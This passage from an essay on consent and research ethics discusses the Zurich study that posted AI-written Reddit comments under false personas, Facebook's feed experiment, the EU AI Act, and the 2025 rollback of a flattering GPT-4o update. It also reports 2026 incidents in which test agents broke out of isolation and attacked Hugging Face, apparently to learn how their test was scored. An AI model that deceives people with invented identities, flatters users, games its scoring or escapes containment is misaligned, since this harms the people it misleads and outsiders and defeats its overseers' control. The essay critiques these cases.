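Some of the success may have come from lying, since an invented witness can be persuasive without a good argument. In *META*, an April 2025 post to the forum's members, the moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) revealed that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said they had checked every comment to make sure it was harmless.

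Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes two critics of the study. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell worried that people on the forum might no longer trust that they were talking to one another. Individual consent forms would not have prevented that harm, because even members who never encountered one of the AI accounts now have a reason to doubt the next stranger who describes a painful experience.

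The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible. Disclosure would certainly have changed the results, but the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had recently tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving its members. People can also consent to a study without knowing its exact purpose. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* cites the psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who describe fake news studies in which researchers tell participants that the topic is news in general and explain the rest at the end.

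The moderators said they would have refused permission if anyone had asked. Researchers can't treat a likely refusal as a reason not to ask, since permission would then mean nothing.

According to the draft, the University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. The moderators say the researchers originally planned to use arguments based on people's values, then switched to personalised ones without consulting the committee.

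It then became hard to find anyone to answer for the study. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible. According to the moderators, however, the university's ethics commission had investigated and formally warned the principal investigator. The researchers stayed anonymous because they feared reprisals. When 404 Media sent them questions, they referred it to the university, which would not name them. Zurich's data protection commissioner did not know whether to investigate the university or individuals.

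The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. Those steps may protect the next forum, but a woman who had confided in the supposed rape survivor still had nobody she could name and question. The argument that nobody is to blame when a learning machine surprises its makers does not apply here, because people chose the method and approved each comment.

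### Whether people object to the experiment or to what is in it

Facebook chose which posts people saw both before and after the experiment. It could have hidden cheerful posts from everybody on a hunch, without a control group, and there would have been no study for a journal to express concern about. It seems odd to object to such choices only when a company tries to learn their effects.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that many people object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either one untested. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine areas of life. In one scenario, a hospital can print safety precautions on doctors' badges or put them on a poster. People often approved of using either policy for everyone, but disapproved of assigning patients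 to one or the other at random to see which worked better.

Critics doubted the analysis because people might be objecting to one of the policies tested rather than to experimenting itself. Suppose half of the participants like badges and hate posters, while the other half feel the opposite. Both policies get middling average ratings, but everyone dislikes the experiment because it includes a policy they hate. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reported that the effect disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested once they corrected the analysis.

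Meyer's group responded by having each person rate both the policies and the experiment. The abstract in *Is randomization repugnant?* (2020) describes five such studies, which again found people who disapproved of an experiment while approving of what it compared. Nina Mazar and colleagues later concluded that the effect is neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that Mazar's exact repetition of the original study had reproduced its result perfectly, and that only versions with altered scenarios had failed. So the effect seems real in some cases, but nobody knows how common it is.

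In her slides for a 2019 talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer argues that hospitals, businesses, schools and governments often have an ethical obligation to experiment, because they control what happens to people who cannot easily go elsewhere. Robodebt supports her argument, because a randomised trial that checked the debts against payslips would have wronged a few hundred people instead of more than 400,000.

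Her argument does not settle the question of consent. It applies only to experiments in which both options are acceptable, and the Zurich experiment was not one. Few members of r/ChangeMyView would have accepted a policy of filling the forum with machine-written comments presented as the words of rape victims, so their objection had nothing to do with randomisation.

The Facebook study is closer to what Meyer has in mind. But people who accept an untested policy and reject a test can make their views consistent in two ways, and the inconsistency alone gives them no reason to prefer either. They could become more tolerant of experiments, or they could decide that the company should have asked them before changing their feeds for any reason.

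Being unable to go elsewhere also matters to consent. Even if a hospital is obliged to find out which treatment works better, its patients are not automatically obliged to take part in the test. A better solution, described in Rethinking Clinical Trials' summary of Meyer's talk, is to tell patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and ask if they would help find out.

Facebook could have done the same. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 40,000 people in each group to detect an effect as small as the larger one Facebook found. Facebook had hundreds of millions of users, and could have invited some of them to accept unspecified changes to their feeds for a month, with an explanation at the end. Volunteers might have differed from other users, and might have watched their own moods more closely. That would have made the result a little less reliable, which seems acceptable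 in a study of this kind.

### Which rules bind whom

In the United States, a researcher's duty to ask for consent depends largely on who employs and funds her. The Common Rule, the main set of federal rules on research with human subjects, applies to research that federal agencies support. Relias Media's *Special Report* explains that Facebook did not have to follow it because it was a private company with no federal research money. Verma made the same point and added that the Common Rule did not stop academics from using the data once the company had collected it.

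A company can run an experiment that a university would have to review, and then let academics analyse it. This is now common. For *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19 vaccination across countries*, academics used the testing service of Meta, Facebook's parent company, to test versions of an advertisement on people in six countries. Their university's board let them proceed without users' consent because Meta handled all contact with users and passed on only totals. This arrangement protects people's data, but it doesn't restrict what researchers might show them.

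University rules do not always require consent either. Michael Luca of Harvard Business School told Discover that a review board would probably have approved Facebook's study, because boards do not insist on consent when a study influences people only slightly, involves no outright lies and does little harm. The Zurich study fails that standard because it used accounts with false identities. The standard is sensible for trivial tests, such as comparing two button colours. It is harder to apply to tests that affect people's moods, because researchers have to judge in advance that the harm will be minor, which is partly what they are trying to find out.

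Under the EU's AI Act, whether a test requires consent depends on how risky the system is and whether it is already on sale. Article 60 covers real-world tests of certain high-risk systems before they reach the market, including systems that decide on jobs or public benefits. The supplier needs a public authority to approve its test plan and can normally test for up to six months, extendable once by another six. Article 61 requires participants' informed consent. They can leave at any time without giving a reason, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them. Police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided the test does not harm the participants.

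The Act does not require consent once the system is on sale. When the Act's postponed duties take effect, a benefits agency will have to tell claimants that it uses such a system to help decide their cases, and some claimants will be able to demand an explanation. Suppliers will have to monitor their products and report serious incidents.

So the agency would have needed consent from the woman with the wrongful debt before including her in a six-month trial with 500 others. If it waited until the program was on sale and then applied it to all 100,000 cases, it would only have to inform her. This makes some sense, because by then the supplier must have checked that the program meets the Act's requirements. But those checks cannot reveal everything that will happen when a whole country's claimants depend on it. General use is therefore also an experiment, and a much larger one, but the Act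 doesn't give people the right to refuse it.

### A release withdrawn within days

Chatbots for the general public mostly fall outside the Act's consent rules, and their makers often learn about problems after release. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

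In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's standard evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and warned that such a model could encourage people's anger or impulsive actions.

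The trial on users was the kind of comparison Meyer recommends, but it still didn't reveal the problem, since people tend to like flattery. A randomised test measures only what its designers choose to measure. Robodebt's managers made a similar mistake if they judged their pilot by the money it recovered.

OpenAI could withdraw the model quickly because it runs the model on its own computers and still had the previous version. The company had not dismissed any caseworkers or destroyed any files. Few technologies are so easy to reverse, and that is a good reason to be more relaxed about testing such technologies in use. But if, for example, someone had decided that weekend to stop taking medication, with the chatbot's encouragement, restoring the old model could not have undone that decision.

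### Tests that reached outsiders

A test can also harm people who are not its subjects. In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world while OpenAI tested their computer security skills. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored.

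Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The victim therefore knew about the attack before the experimenter knew it was responsible, which is very close to what Wiener had feared. OpenAI published its findings and said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation.

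OpenAI has also had to answer for breaches in Australia involving the portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, published by The Straits Times in October 2026, reports that the company expressed regret but avoided full public scrutiny. An inquiry that can question a named company is far more than Reddit's users got, but patients who want to know what happened need to hear the answers too.

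Public bodies can cause the same kind of harm. Business Standard (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reported that a test by the British government's AI Security Institute reached an outsider, the maintainer of an open-source project. The institute exists to find dangers in companies' systems before the public is exposed to them. That is a good reason to let it run risky tests, but it owes outsiders the same care that a company does.

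The testers in these cases could not have asked for consent, because they did not intend to involve these people and could not have known whom to ask. Rules for human subjects don't help much, since they protect the people researchers set out to study. Outsiders depend on the testers to contain the experiment and to notice quickly if it escapes. If it does, the testers should tell those affected at once and pay for the repairs, without waiting for the victims to work out who attacked them.
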